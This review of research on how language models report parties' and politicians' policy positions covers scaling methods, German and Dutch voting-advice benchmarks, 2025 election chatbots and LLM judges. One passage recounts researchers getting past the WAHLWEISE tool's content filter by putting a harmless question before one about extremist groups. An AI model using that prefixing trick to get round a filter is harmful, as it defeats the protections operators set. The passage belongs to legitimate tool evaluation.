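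Le Mens and Gallego (2025) ran a stricter check in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, using 899 tweets that members of the US Congress posted after GPT-4's training data ended. Neither the models nor the human raters were told who wrote the tweets. The best models' placements still correlated very highly with the human ratings.

### Scoring each sentence and averaging

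Le Mens and Gallego's method is simpler than summarising. They give the model one sentence or tweet at a time and ask it to place the text from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or to answer "NA" if the text isn't relevant. They then average the numerical answers to get the author's position. If five sentences get 20, 30, NA, 25 and 45, the average is 120 / 4 = 30.

They tested the method on four kinds of text:

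| Texts | Reference data |
|---|---|
| 899 tweets by members of Congress | About 20 people's ratings of each tweet |
| 100 tweets from each of 98 US senators | Ideal points from roll-call votes |
| 18 British party manifestos | Experts' ratings of the sentences |
| 36 European Parliament speeches in 10 languages | Ratings by online workers, from translations |

The best models' correlations with these references exceeded 0.90. The human ratings were very consistent, with a reliability of 0.92 for the tweets and 0.98 or 0.99 for the manifestos and speeches, which made such high correlations possible.

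The senators are the most useful case for studying individual politicians. Their scores from tweets matched their voting records well within each party as well as overall, so the method did more than separate Democrats from Republicans. Agreement with donation-based scores was weaker within parties, as it is for most measures. Senators tweet a lot, but Le Mens and Gallego still had to leave out two who had posted fewer than 100 times in two years, and many local candidates would also fall short.

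Averaging gives every relevant sentence equal weight, so a manifesto with one pledge to abolish income tax and nineteen mild sentences about simpler tax forms would be scored as moderate on tax. A human reader would probably give the pledge far more weight, and so might a model that summarised the whole section first.

Le Mens and Gallego found no general rule for whether to split a text. Scoring a whole manifesto in one prompt worked less well than averaging the scores of its sentences, while putting all of a senator's tweets in one prompt made little difference. They advise researchers to check the method against reference data for each new use, even though it performed well in all four of their own uses.

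### Why a high correlation can hide wrong levels

Nearly all these results are correlations, which measure whether a model's scores rise and fall with the reference scores, but not whether the model's scores are right. Suppose experts and three models each place five invented parties on a scale from 0 (more public spending) to 10 (lower taxes).

| | Experts | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
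| Party A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Party B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Party C | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Party D | 6 | 8 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Party E | 8 | 10 | 6.5 | 8 |
| **Correlation with experts** | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| **Average signed error** | | +2.0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| **Regression slope** | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Models 1 and 2 have perfect correlations, but all their placements are wrong. Model 1 puts each party two points too far towards lower taxes. Model 2 halves the distances between parties, so they look more alike than they are. Model 3 has the lowest correlation and doesn't distinguish A from B or C from D, but its placements are the closest to the experts' on average.

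The experts' scores would match a voter whose own position is 6 with Party D, but Model 1's scores would match her with Party C, which is really two points away.

The other rows of the table reveal what the correlation hides. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's placement and the reference, ignoring direction. The average signed error keeps the direction, so it picks up a shift like Model 1's. The regression slope shows how many points the model's score rises, on average, for each one-point rise in the reference:

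slope = correlation × (spread of the model's scores / spread of the reference scores),

where spread means the standard deviation. A slope well below 1 is a sign of compression, though random errors also lower it, and a slope above 1 is a sign of exaggeration. None of these figures is enough alone. Model 2's average signed error is close to zero because its errors on the left and right nearly cancel out.

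### Compressed extremes

Caliskan and colleagues found compression like Model 2's when they had language models code real manifestos. They gave five models the Manifesto Project's coding scheme and had them assign a category to each of 140,432 pieces of text from 84 German, British and US manifestos. They then used these codes to calculate the project's standard left-right index. ChatGPT 3.5's index matched the one from human coding best, with a correlation of 0.86, but the models generally placed left-wing and right-wing parties too close to the centre.

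Caliskan and colleagues report in their published article that the models rate the manifestos as 73.64% less extreme than they really are, which overstates the effect. The figure comes from regressions that predict the human index from a model's index. The average slope was about 1.74, and the researchers subtracted 1. But if a model's score of 10 corresponds to a human score of 17.4, the model's score is about 42% less extreme.

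Those regressions run in the opposite direction to the one in the table above, so here a slope above 1 indicates compression. The product of the two slopes is the squared correlation. For ChatGPT 3.5, the slope was 1.67 and the squared correlation was 0.75, so the slope in the table's direction is 0.75 / 1.67, or about 0.45. Two parties 20 points apart in the human coding would be about 9 points apart in ChatGPT's. Any report of a slope should state which set of scores the regression predicts.

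Some of this compression probably comes from the method, because misfiled statements pull the left-right index towards zero and the models classified each piece of text without its context. So the result doesn't prove that a model would describe a radical manifesto as moderate if given the whole document. All five models are also long out of date.

### A shift in the 2024 European elections

Corti and Siraj found an error closer to Model 1's in their study of environmental positions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro score manifestos sentence by sentence. Scores ran from 0 to 5, with higher scores for greener positions. They then compared the averages with the 2024 Chapel Hill survey for 25 parties in five countries.

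| | Environmental protection | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Average signed error | +0.74 | +0.83 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Parties within one standard deviation of the experts' average | 57% | 39% |

The models ranked the parties well but rated them greener than the experts did. On environmental protection, the average signed error is almost as large as the mean absolute error, so most errors must have been in the same direction. The models spread the parties about as widely as the experts did, so the scores were shifted with little compression.

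Corti and Siraj's main explanation, the difference between what parties promise and what they do in office, can't account for the whole shift, because the shift's size depended on the model. On climate change it ranged from 0.51 to 1.12 points, although all three models received the same sentences. The scales also differ. The experts' scale has a neutral midpoint, but on the models' scale a neutral sentence and a hostile one could both score zero. The models' averages also left out every sentence that didn't mention the issue, so a party whose only relevant sentence spoke favourably of forests would score as very green.

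Disagreement among the models gave some warning of error, since the more they differed on a party, the further their placements tended to be from the experts' (rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.43 on the two issues). This warning was less clear because GPT-4o treated only about 4% of sentences as relevant, compared with roughly a quarter for the other two models. Each batch of sentences also included the party's name and parliamentary group. The models were instructed not to infer positions from these labels, but a run without them would be needed to rule out the possibility that the models drew on what they already knew about the parties.

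### Salience is harder to recover

Models are much worse at judging how much an issue matters to a party. In *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, Benoit and Laver gave 246 complete manifestos to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked how important the same six issues were. They tried four kinds of question and compared the answers with expert ratings.

| How the model rated the issues | Average correlation with experts |
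|---|---|
| A separate score from 0 to 10 for each | 0.43 |
| Shares that add up to 1 | 0.48 |
| A ranking | 0.45 |
| Choices between two issues at a time | 0.27 |

The experts had rated each issue separately, so they could rate all six as very important. When Benoit and Laver converted those ratings into shares as well, the average correlation rose to 0.63, based on the 72 manifestos with expert ratings for every issue. This comparison is fairer, but the correlation is still well below the roughly 0.90 for most positions.

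Pairwise questions, which work well for ranking senators, did worst here. Each answer shows only which issue has the larger share, so 0.20 against 0.19 counts the same as 0.40 against 0.01. Asking for the shares directly preserves the size of the difference.

Part of the problem is that parties usually state their positions in manifestos but seldom say which issues matter less to them, since that could offend voters who care about those issues. Most manifestos also devote long sections to the economy and social policy, whatever the party's priorities. Gemini and the Manifesto Project's human coding both gave these two issues more weight than the experts did. Corti and Siraj also had trouble measuring salience. The rank correlation between the models' and the experts' salience scores was 0.45 for environmental protection and only 0.04 for climate change.

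Benoit and Laver also included a seventh issue, defence against asteroids, to test whether Gemini would keep to the text. Gemini always gave it zero importance, so the model didn't invent a priority that no manifesto mentions. But it could still have used a green party's reputation when judging how much the environment mattered to that party.

### Whether the prose is accurate

A voter who asks a language model about a manifesto usually gets a few paragraphs, and none of these studies measures whether such paragraphs are accurate. The summaries in Benoit and colleagues' procedure are the most similar to them. The researchers read many of these summaries and found them typically clear and relevant, but their published tests score only the final numbers.

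An inaccurate summary of a manifesto can still produce an accurate score. Suppose a manifesto promises a top tax rate of 45% on incomes above €100,000, and the summary reports 50% on incomes above €80,000. Both versions describe a party that favours fairly high taxes and spending, so both might score 2 out of 7. The correlation with the experts' scores would not change, but a voter earning €90,000 and relying on the summary would wrongly expect to pay the new rate.

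Summaries can also include positions that the manifesto doesn't contain. When a manifesto didn't mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to note this and then suggest a likely position based on the party's general ideology. Claude and Gemini were more likely to note the omission and stop there. Partly as a result, 9% of the scores based on GPT-4o's summaries were missing, compared with 21% for Claude's. Researchers may accept guessed positions to fill gaps in a dataset, but a voter could easily mistake them for the party's policy.

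Omissions are even harder to see in a score. If a model's summary of Ellen Marsh's housing plan left out the exemption for newer buildings, the model could still correctly place her as a supporter of rent control. Someone would have to compare the summary with the plan to find the mistake.

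## Tests against parties' official answers to voter questionnaires

Researchers can compare a language model's description of a party's position on a single policy, such as a motorway speed limit, with the party's official answer to a voting advice application. Most of these tests use Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, and one also uses the Dutch StemWijzer. Both applications cover parties, not individual politicians.

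### Where the answer key comes from

The German Federal Agency for Civic Education has published a Wahl-O-Mat for every major state, federal and European election since 2002. Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) explain how it is made in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*. A team that includes political scientists, statisticians and young voters drafts short propositions. The parties receive these in advance, and each officially answers "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" and can add a written reason. The version for the February 2025 federal election had 38 propositions, including one that Germany should continue to support Ukraine militarily and one concerning a minimum wage of €15 by 2026.

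The application ranks parties for a voter by giving each party 1 point for each answer that matches the voter's, 0.5 if only one of them is neutral, and 0 for the opposite answer. If a voter agrees with three propositions and a party answered "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", the match is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 50%.

StemWijzer, a questionnaire run by the Dutch organisation ProDemos, also contains propositions and parties' official answers to them. Peters and colleagues used 30 of its propositions from the 2025 parliamentary election in their *Polistemics* benchmark.

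These answers are useful as reference data. Every party responds to the same wording for the same election, so researchers don't have to infer its position. They can use the parties' written reasons to check a model's prose as well as its one-word answers.

### What an official answer can leave out

Parties write their own answers, knowing that voters will read them during a campaign. A party with an unpopular plan can answer "neutral", and the data don't distinguish this from real indifference. In 2025 the centre-right CDU/CSU answered "neutral" on whether the law should restrict strikes in critical infrastructure. A model that gives this answer describes the official position correctly, even if the party's leaders privately favour one side.

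A label can also be misleading without the party's reason for it. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) includes a 2021 proposition from Saxony-Anhalt that Jewish institutions need permanent police guards. The right-wing AfD answered "disagree", but its reason begins "We want to permanently ensure the protection". The party may have been trying to make an unpopular answer sound better. Even so, a model that said the AfD opposed protecting Jewish institutions would match the label but contradict the party's stated reason.

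"Disagree" doesn't show the direction of the disagreement. A party could reject a €15 minimum wage because it wants €17 or because it wants no legal minimum at all. Real-O-Mat, a rival tool described in heise online's *Bundestag election*, lets voters who disagree with a proposal say whether it goes too far or not far enough. It also takes parties' positions from decisions in the last parliament, whereas Wahl-O-Mat records what parties want voters to know. The two tools could therefore give different answer keys for the same party.

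Some entries are incomplete. The BSW, a party founded in 2024, gave reasons for only 17 of the 38 propositions in 2025. Parties also sometimes change an answer after publication, so a benchmark has to record which version it used.

### Recall from memory

Batzner and colleagues collected 418 propositions from ten state elections and one federal election, with the official answers of 67 parties. They tested six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, all long out of date. The models had limited success in stating the parties' positions and did worst on centrist parties. One plausible explanation is that a model can guess most of the AfD's answers from the party's general image but has more trouble with a centrist party, which may side with the left on one proposition and the right on the next.

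Most of the percentages from this project measure the models' own political leanings, not how accurately they describe parties' positions. In the first version of *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024), the models gave their own answers to the propositions. GPT-4o's answers matched the Greens' at 73.5% and the AfD's at 36.7%.

A role-play experiment comes closer to testing how well a model describes politicians' positions. Batzner and colleagues told ChatGPT-3.5 that it was a particular parliamentary leader, gave it some biographical facts, and had it answer all the propositions. When it played Alice Weidel of the AfD, its agreement with her party was 55.9%, up from 43.3% with no role, but its agreement with the CDU/CSU and the liberal FDP was higher, at about 64% each. The comparison uses the party's official answers, and Weidel might personally disagree with some of them.

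According to Batzner and colleagues, users of the chatbot platform Character.ai had created 22 imitations of the AfD politician Alice Weidel by April 2025, which had 341,486 chats in total. The most popular one's answers had a 58% match with the AfD's official positions.

Half-points inflate the scores, so a match of 56% or 58% doesn't necessarily mean that more than half the answers were right. In a larger set of Wahl-O-Mat answers, 47.5% are "agree", 39.7% "disagree" and 12.8% "neutral". The table shows what a program would score on that set by giving the same answer every time.

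| Constant answer | Only exact matches count | Half a point when one side is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 47.5% | 53.9% |
| Disagree | 39.7% | 46.1% |
| Neutral | 12.8% | 56.4% |

When half-points are counted, a program that always answers "neutral" scores 56.4%. The AfD's mix of answers will differ somewhat, but the imitations of Weidel probably scored little better than such a program.

### The German public-sector benchmark

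The larger set comes from MÖVE, a benchmark by Germany's federal printing company, Bundesdruckerei, for public bodies choosing a language model. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes it briefly, and *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes it in more detail. The researchers gave 39 models a proposition, the name of a party and the election year, and asked how that party had answered. The test covers 4,788 positions of 64 parties from the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025, and only exact matches count as correct.

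DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini tied for first place with 67.1%, and the tenth-best model scored 60.1%. Always answering "agree" would score 47.5%, so the top two models made about 37% fewer errors than that rule, or (67.1 − 47.5) / (100 − 47.5), but still got about a third of the answers wrong. The official answers to the older questionnaires had been online for years, so the scores should have been much higher if the models had memorised them.

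Larger models tended to do better, with exceptions. Among European models, the median was about 58.7% for both medium-sized and large ones and 31.2% for small ones. Random guessing among three options would get about 33%, so some small models probably overused "neutral" or gave replies that the scoring program couldn't read. GPT-4o scored 62.4%, almost five points below the smaller GPT-4o Mini. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the test covered nearly 5,000 positions. The gap might come from differences in how readily the models choose "neutral", since the prompt offers no way to say "I don't know". A model that picks "neutral" when unsure will be wrong 87% of the time.

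Voters would also want to know whether the errors are concentrated among small parties. Dalerci and colleagues break their results down by developer, region and model size, but not by party. The composition of the data gives some idea of how much this could matter. The 4,788 positions amount to 126 complete questionnaires of 38 propositions. The six parties that have been prominent throughout the period, plus the BSW in 2025, account for about 25 of these, or a fifth. The rest come from parties that most voters never consider. Suppose a model gets 85% right for the prominent parties and 63% for the others. Its overall score is

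0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.63 = 0.67.

A model that gets 67% right for every party would have the same overall score but be much less useful to a typical voter.

All ten leading models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. *Polistemics* supports this with an incidental result. When given no evidence about a party's position, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash sometimes answered from memory anyway. On the German questions, 93% of Claude's answers from memory and 79% of Qwen's matched the official position. These figures are not directly comparable with 67.1%, because they cover only seven well-known parties, one recent election, and the questions that the models answered without evidence. They do suggest that the lower score partly reflects obscure parties and older models.

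### Two election tools in the 2025 campaign

Giving a language model party programmes should help with obscure positions, and two German tools were built on that idea. Five students from two Munich universities and Cambridge built Wahl.Chat, according to the Technical University of Munich's page *wahl.chat*. WAHLWEISE had been available since the state elections of 2024. Both tools search party programmes for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. Wahl.Chat used a version of GPT-4 and could also search the web, while WAHLWEISE used one of Meta's Llama models.

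Dormuth and colleagues tested both tools in the weeks before the election. They asked each tool 380 questions in German, covering all 38 propositions for five parties (the SPD, Greens, FDP, CDU and AfD) with two prompts. In the first prompt, they asked whether the party is neutral towards, in favour of or against the statement. In the second, they asked whether the party agrees with it or not.

Wahl.Chat's answer differed from the official one in 25% of cases and WAHLWEISE's in 54%. Peters and colleagues cite these two figures as the range for earlier systems. Wahl.Chat's rate ranged from 21% for the AfD to 32% for the Greens, a difference of roughly 8 of the 76 answers per party, which could be chance.

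Wahl.Chat gave the opposite of the official answer in 21 of the 380 cases (5.5%). In the other four-fifths of its deviations, either its answer or the official one was neutral. These deviations are less serious. A voter who reads that the FDP has no clear view on a policy it supports learns too little, but isn't falsely told that the party opposes it.

One of the 21 reversals shows how the error can arise. The FDP agreed with the proposition that the law should still allow new heating systems to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat found relevant passages and correctly reported that the party favoured climate-friendly technology, open competition between technologies and carbon trading. It then wrongly inferred that the party would probably oppose heating with fossil fuels alone. But the proposition concerned what should be legal, and a party that favours open competition between technologies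 has a reason to keep gas heating legal.

The wording of the prompt also affected the answers. When Dormuth and colleagues asked about automated facial recognition at railway stations with the first prompt, Wahl.Chat answered that the AfD rejected it. With the second prompt, it answered that the party demanded modern surveillance technology, which could include facial recognition.

WAHLWEISE was far more sensitive to the prompt. In 99 of the 190 combinations of party and proposition, it answered "neutral" or "agree" to the first prompt and "disagree" to the second. No combination changed in the opposite direction. The SPD supported military aid to Ukraine in both its official answer and its programme, but WAHLWEISE answered the first prompt by saying that the party had no clear position and the second by saying that it disagreed. The second prompt seems to have made WAHLWEISE treat missing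 evidence as disagreement.

### How many of the deviations are errors?

The scoring makes the tools look somewhat worse than they were. The second prompt offers no neutral option, and "no" is a defensible reply when the question is whether a neutral party agrees with a proposition. For WAHLWEISE, Dormuth and colleagues also counted replies as "neutral" if they were refusals or stated that the context was insufficient. For example, the tool's filter blocked the proposition on abortion for every party. This counted as a deviation for any party that had answered "agree", although a blocked question doesn't give the voter a false belief.

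The tools and the answer key also rest on different documents. TU Dortmund (2025) reported in its press release on the study that the tools' answers sometimes deviate strongly from the party programmes. But the percentages measure agreement with the parties' Wahl-O-Mat answers, and a programme may not address the exact proposition. When asked whether the Greens wanted to abolish the higher EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars, Wahl.Chat once inferred that they were probably against abolition. Two days later, it answered the same prompt by stating that the material contained no explicit position. If the programme didn't settle the question, the second answer was better, regardless of the party's Wahl-O-Mat answer.

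The study would be hard to repeat exactly. When the researchers retested a few answers days later, some had changed, especially Wahl.Chat's. The paper describes asking about one party at a time, but the sample prompts in TU Dortmund's *Analyse von KI-Wahlhilfen* (2025), an annex to the press release, ask about all parties at once. Tools this sensitive to wording could give different results for the two versions.

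Dormuth and colleagues also tried to provoke false answers from WAHLWEISE. They took 54 sensitive terms, including names of extremist groups, from the website of Germany's domestic intelligence service. When they asked for the parties' attitudes to each one, the filter blocked 43. They then put a harmless question about education and digitisation before one asking which party was most likely to represent the group's values, which got past the filter for all 43 blocked terms. For one banned right-wing extremist group, WAHLWEISE named the FDP, saying that both had a "liberal and cosmopolitan attitude". Few voters would type such a question, and it wrongly assumes that some party fits, but a tool advertised as objective should have rejected that assumption.

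WAHLWEISE's developers wrote in 2024 that the abilities of such systems needed further study. TUM's *Wahl.chat* argues for Wahl.Chat on the grounds that voters can ask their own questions instead of working through a fixed list. TU Dortmund reports that Emmanuel Müller, one of the Dortmund researchers, also saw deeper exploration of issues as an advantage of AI tools. A test that sorts every reply into three categories doesn't measure this benefit, though freer conversations are also harder to check.

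### How *Polistemics* separates reading from searching

Wahl.Chat's errors could come from searching for text or from interpreting it. Peters and colleagues removed the search step and tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash in May and June 2026 on 485 official positions (245 German and 240 Dutch).

They first had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrite each party's reason as a passage of four to six sentences that opens with a plain statement of the position. They then asked the three models for a brief answer, with citations, on the party's position on the proposition. They told the models to use the passage and to say so if it didn't contain the answer, but did not forbid outside knowledge.

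Each question appeared in a baseline version and up to five altered ones. The last column gives the average score on the German material.

| Version | What the model received | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One clear passage | 97% |
| Noisy | The clear passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of baseline |
| Counterfactual | An opposing party's position, presented as this party's own | Within 1 point of baseline |
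| Absent | No passage | 86% |
| Vague | The passage rewritten to conceal the position | 85% |
| Contradictory | The clear passage and one giving the opposite position | 80% |

The vague versions imitate evasive politicians. In one, the CDU/CSU's support for arming Ukraine became a statement that peace in Europe was a priority of the highest strategic importance, with no indication whether the party would send weapons.

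For the contradictory and counterfactual versions, the researchers used a passage from a party with the opposite position. They chose the party by distance, meaning the average absolute difference between two parties' answers, with "disagree" scored as 0, "neutral" as 0.5 and "agree" as 1. If one party's answers to four propositions are 1, 0, 1 and 0.5, and another's are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the distance is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375. The contradictory passage came from the closest party that took the opposite side, which made the conflict believable. The counterfactual passage came from the most distant such party, which made it clash with what the model had learned in training.

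### What counts as a good answer

Three smaller models judged the answers by replying yes or no to a list of 13 questions, not all of which apply to every version. The majority decided. The questions fall into three groups:

- **Faithfulness:** whether the answer reports the position accurately and adds no claims that the passage doesn't contain.
- **Impartiality:** whether it praises or criticises the position, adds loaded words, softens the party's language, or presents the party's opinions as facts.
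- **Calibration:** whether its confidence fits the evidence. A definite answer passes when the passage is clear and fails when the passage is vague, contradictory or missing.

The score for each version is the average of the three groups' scores. A model's overall score is the geometric mean of its version scores, which penalises unevenness. A model with 100% on one version and 64% on another would get √(1.00 × 0.64) = 80%, less than the ordinary average of 82%. On the German material, Claude scored 91.8% overall, GPT 91.3% and Qwen 86.6%.

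Impartiality averaged 98% and calibration 85%, so the high impartiality scores partly hide problems elsewhere. If impartiality on the vague passages was also about 98%, then faithfulness and calibration together averaged only about 78% there. The totals for vague and missing passages are similar but measure different things, because the 86% for missing passages is a calibration score alone. An answer can't be faithful to a passage that doesn't exist.

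The models scored near-perfectly on the counterfactual version by reporting what the passage said, even when it assigned a party the position of its most distant opponent. This is the right behaviour if a party has changed its position since the model was trained. But if a web search returns a page that misattributes a policy, a model that behaves this way will repeat the error to the voter.

### False certainty

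When there was no passage, GPT always declined to answer and scored 100%. Claude scored 83% and Qwen 74%, because they often noted that the evidence was missing and then answered from memory. The benchmark counts such answers as failures even when they are correct, as they usually were. This scoring is debatable, because a voter who reads "the documents don't cover this, but the party has opposed it in the past" has received a warning and probably a correct answer. However, the model's memory may be out of date, and the voter can't easily tell when it is.

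The models' failures were less visible when a passage was vague. In 39% of these cases, they didn't mention that the passage left the position open, and in 24% they added claims it didn't contain. The two failures tended to occur together. The models were much better at noticing a missing document than a vague one. Politicians often avoid questions, so noticing vagueness matters at least as much.

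When given contradictory German passages, GPT and Qwen often adopted the position in the first passage and ignored the second. Claude mentioned both but didn't fully describe either. Peters and colleagues suggest that GPT and Qwen preferred the first passage because it usually gave the party's real position, which matched what the models had already learned. A preference for whichever passage comes first would produce the same result. Reversing the order of the passages would distinguish between the two explanations.

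For the BSW and the Dutch farmers' party BBB, both fairly new, the models typically merged the two opposing passages into a compromise that neither contained. If a model has little information about a party, it may not detect that one of the passages is wrong.

### Party names and output language

With clear passages, the scores for German parties all fell between 94% and 99%. The gaps between parties widened when the evidence was poor. Averaged over the versions, the difference between the best- and worst-scoring party was 4.7 points for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. The largest gap was for Die Linke, a left-wing party. Qwen scored 28 points lower on Die Linke than on the other parties when the passage was missing, because it answered from memory more often. The BSW sometimes had notably high scores, but these are based on only 17 propositions.

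To test whether party names caused such differences, the researchers replaced them with labels such as "Party A" in the baseline and vague versions. With vague passages, faithfulness and calibration improved slightly for most parties, as one would expect if a familiar name leads a model to fill gaps from memory. But for the BSW, GPT and Qwen did clearly worse without the name. With clear passages, replacing the names made little difference except to how much the models softened a party's language.

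In a second experiment, the models read the passages in the original language but answered in English. This considerably reduced the differences in how much they softened each German party's positions, and changed little else. Findings from tests in English may therefore not hold for voters who ask in German.

### Softened rhetoric

A model can report a party's position correctly but make it sound milder than the party did. This softening was the most common failure of impartiality, especially for GPT. It was more frequent in the counterfactual version, where the share of answers that kept the party's tone fell by about 13 percentage points on average, and by 17 for GPT. Models softened the AfD's language most when they were given its real name, and calling it "Party A" reduced the softening more than for any other party. The label made the least difference for the centre-left SPD. Peters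 and colleagues conclude that models shift political language towards a neutral register, so they change the tone most for parties whose language is furthest from it.

This difference in tone could matter to voters. Two parties may both "disagree" with a policy, but if one calls it a betrayal and the other calls it mistaken, voters learn different things about their priorities and the kind of politics they practise. But many people would prefer a calm summary to campaign language. The prompt had also asked for a brief answer, and shortening a passage tends to remove its emphatic words.

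Gemini had often made the parties sound more emphatic than they were, which complicates the finding. The Dutch Socialist Party, for instance, explained in three short sentences why the police shouldn't register demonstrators. In Gemini's rewritten passage, the right to protest was "inalienable" and the party opposed surveillance "fiercely". Intensifying words rose from 0.46 to 0.95 per 100 words in the German data and from 0.47 to 1.15 in the Dutch data. A model that toned down such a passage may have brought it closer to the party's own words. Peters and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much a passage had grown in length and how much models softened it. This makes the differences between parties more credible, but the overall rate of softening is still uncertain.

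### The Dutch replication

The Dutch results ranked the models and the difficulty of the versions in the same order. Scores were higher overall, especially for calibration, and the gaps between parties were smaller. When the passage was missing, Qwen answered from memory more often for the Socialist Party and the right-wing PVV, much as it had for Die Linke.

Two German findings did not recur. The Dutch answers did not favor the first of two contradictory passages, which weakens any claim that models generally do. Removing party names led to a similar reduction in softening only when the models answered in English, and that reduction was about half as large as the German one.

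### Can models judge models?

*Polistemics* did not check the verdicts of its three judging models against human verdicts, which is its main weakness. The judges agreed closely on most questions, but they could still share mistakes. Their instructions also gave them a good deal of information in advance, such as when a passage had no determinable position. This helps with scoring but makes them less like independent readers. One of the three, Gemini 3 Flash, had also written the passages.

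Agreement was weakest on softening. The share of answers that passed ranged from 83% to 91% depending on the judge, and when the researchers reran the same judge, its verdicts on softening varied in 18.2% of cases. Peters and colleagues therefore interpret only the comparisons between parties and versions, not the absolute level. Even these comparisons depend on the judges responding consistently to party names. A judge receives the question, the passage and the answer, so replacing "AfD" with "Party A" changes the input to both the judge and the tested model.

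Results from MÖVE suggest that the choice of judge can matter a great deal. For other parts of that benchmark, Dalerci and colleagues had three models score the same 200 answers for each measure. Their scores for whether an answer was faithful to its source had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.51, below the usual minimum of 0.67. GPT-4o Mini tended to reject any claim that the source didn't state explicitly, while Llama 3.3 accepted reasonable inferences. Scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of the same judge. These judges were older models and gave graded scores, whereas Peters and colleagues asked narrower yes-or-no questions and got better agreement.

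All 13 questions also carry equal weight within their groups, so a small unsupported detail and an invented central argument each count as one failure. A party's official "agree" or "disagree" avoids these problems, because a program can compare it directly with a model's one-word answer. A judge is needed only to assess tone, omissions and confidence. Having people from different parties mark a few hundred answers would show how far machine verdicts can replace human ones.

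## Questions that ask for an evaluation

Voters also ask chatbots whether a party is competent or honest, which the party's official answers can't settle the way they can settle whether it supports a €15 minimum wage. Such questions usually mix facts that researchers can check with judgments that nobody can, and researchers have to separate the two before they can score an answer.

### Position issues and valence issues

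Donald Stokes, an American political scientist, introduced the distinction between position and valence issues while criticising the spatial model of elections. In Anthony Downs's 1957 version of the model, parties choose places on a line from left to right and voters pick the party closest to them. Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, argued that this model poorly describes how voters and politicians behave.

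Parties advocate different government actions on a position issue, and voters disagree about which they prefer. On a valence issue, voters want the same thing, and parties compete over who gets the credit or the blame. *Party strategies* (Magyar, Wagner and Zur, 2023) quotes Stokes's description of voters who react to "the association of the parties with some goal or state or symbol" that they like or dislike. One of his examples was corruption as an issue in the 1952 presidential election. Neither party favoured it, so voters could only judge which was more likely to end it.

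Moral questions can be position issues too. An earlier book by Berelson, Lazarsfeld and McPhee had separated "position issues" from "style issues", which Stokes understood as a division between material interests and ideals. He pointed out that many of their style issues, such as prohibition and civil liberties, would be position issues under his definitions. Prohibition would count simply because people disagreed about whether the government should ban alcohol.

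### Four phrases that are hard to sort

Under Stokes's definition, a quick test for whether a phrase states a shared goal or a disputed policy is whether any serious candidate would campaign for the opposite. Reducing crime is a shared goal because no serious candidate promises more crime, while longer prison sentences are a disputed policy because some candidates promise shorter ones. Many phrases in political descriptions combine the two.

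| Phrase | What nearly everyone wants | What politicians disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| "Tough on crime" | Less crime | Sentences, bail, police powers |
| "Good for the economy" | Growth and jobs | Taxes, spending, regulation |
| "Moderate" | No shared goal | Potentially any policy |
| "Pro-family" | Families that do well | Abortion, marriage, parental leave, child benefits |

"Tough on crime" usually means that a politician favours harsher punishment, and a researcher can check whether she does. The phrase also suggests that harsher punishment works, and an opponent might describe the same policy as cruel. A model can state only the checkable part by writing "she supports longer sentences for burglary".

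Magyar and colleagues use the economy as their main example. All voters prefer a strong economy to a weak one, so its condition is a valence issue. Whether to strengthen it by raising or cutting taxes and benefits is a position issue. Calling one of these methods "good for the economy" adds a prediction that it will succeed.

Calling a politician "moderate" is mostly a claim about where she stands relative to other politicians, so it is easier to check than it looks. The answer has to specify the comparison group, because a Republican in the middle of the whole Senate would be at the left edge of her own party. The result also depends on the measure. Roll-call scores place Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez near the middle of her cohort of Democrats, although her policies are not near the middle. The word is praise in some contests and an insult in others, especially party primaries.

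"Pro-family" is the hardest of the four. In American politics it often means opposition to abortion and same-sex marriage, but a candidate who wants paid parental leave can claim the label too. Two politicians who disagree about all of these policies could both be "pro-family". Using the label without attribution endorses one side's view of what is good for families. A better description lists the policies and, if the politician uses the label, attributes it to her.

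### The objection that many issues are both

Critics of the distinction note that the same issue can be a valence issue for one person and a position issue for another. *Brexit, Positional Populism, and the Declining Appeal of Valence Politics* applies this to Britain's 2016 referendum. Some voters saw EU membership as a technical question about how to reach goals that everyone shared, while others saw it as purely a matter of political preference. The article suggests that a difference in turnout between these groups may help explain the result.

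Rewording the definition doesn't remove the difficulty. Schneider (1978), in *Memorandum of interest*, took the distinction to depend on whether an issue expresses values "about which there is legitimate disagreement", but people also disagree about which disagreements are legitimate.

De Sio (2010), in *Beyond "position" and "valence"*, replaced the two categories with a continuum based on how many people agree on an issue. If 97% of voters want less corruption and 52% want lower taxes, corruption is near the valence end and taxes are near the positional end. A proposal that 80% support falls between them. In survey data from the 27 EU countries before the 2009 European elections, agreement varied widely between issues and between countries. De Sio and Weber (2014), in *Issue Yield*, proposed a model of party strategy that doesn't require the dichotomy.

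The objection holds for topics, but it matters less for tests of language models, because they score individual claims. Even though nobody can say whether "Brexit" as a whole is a valence issue, we can still distinguish a checkable claim about a politician's record, such as "she voted for the withdrawal agreement", from an evaluation, such as "she handled Brexit well".

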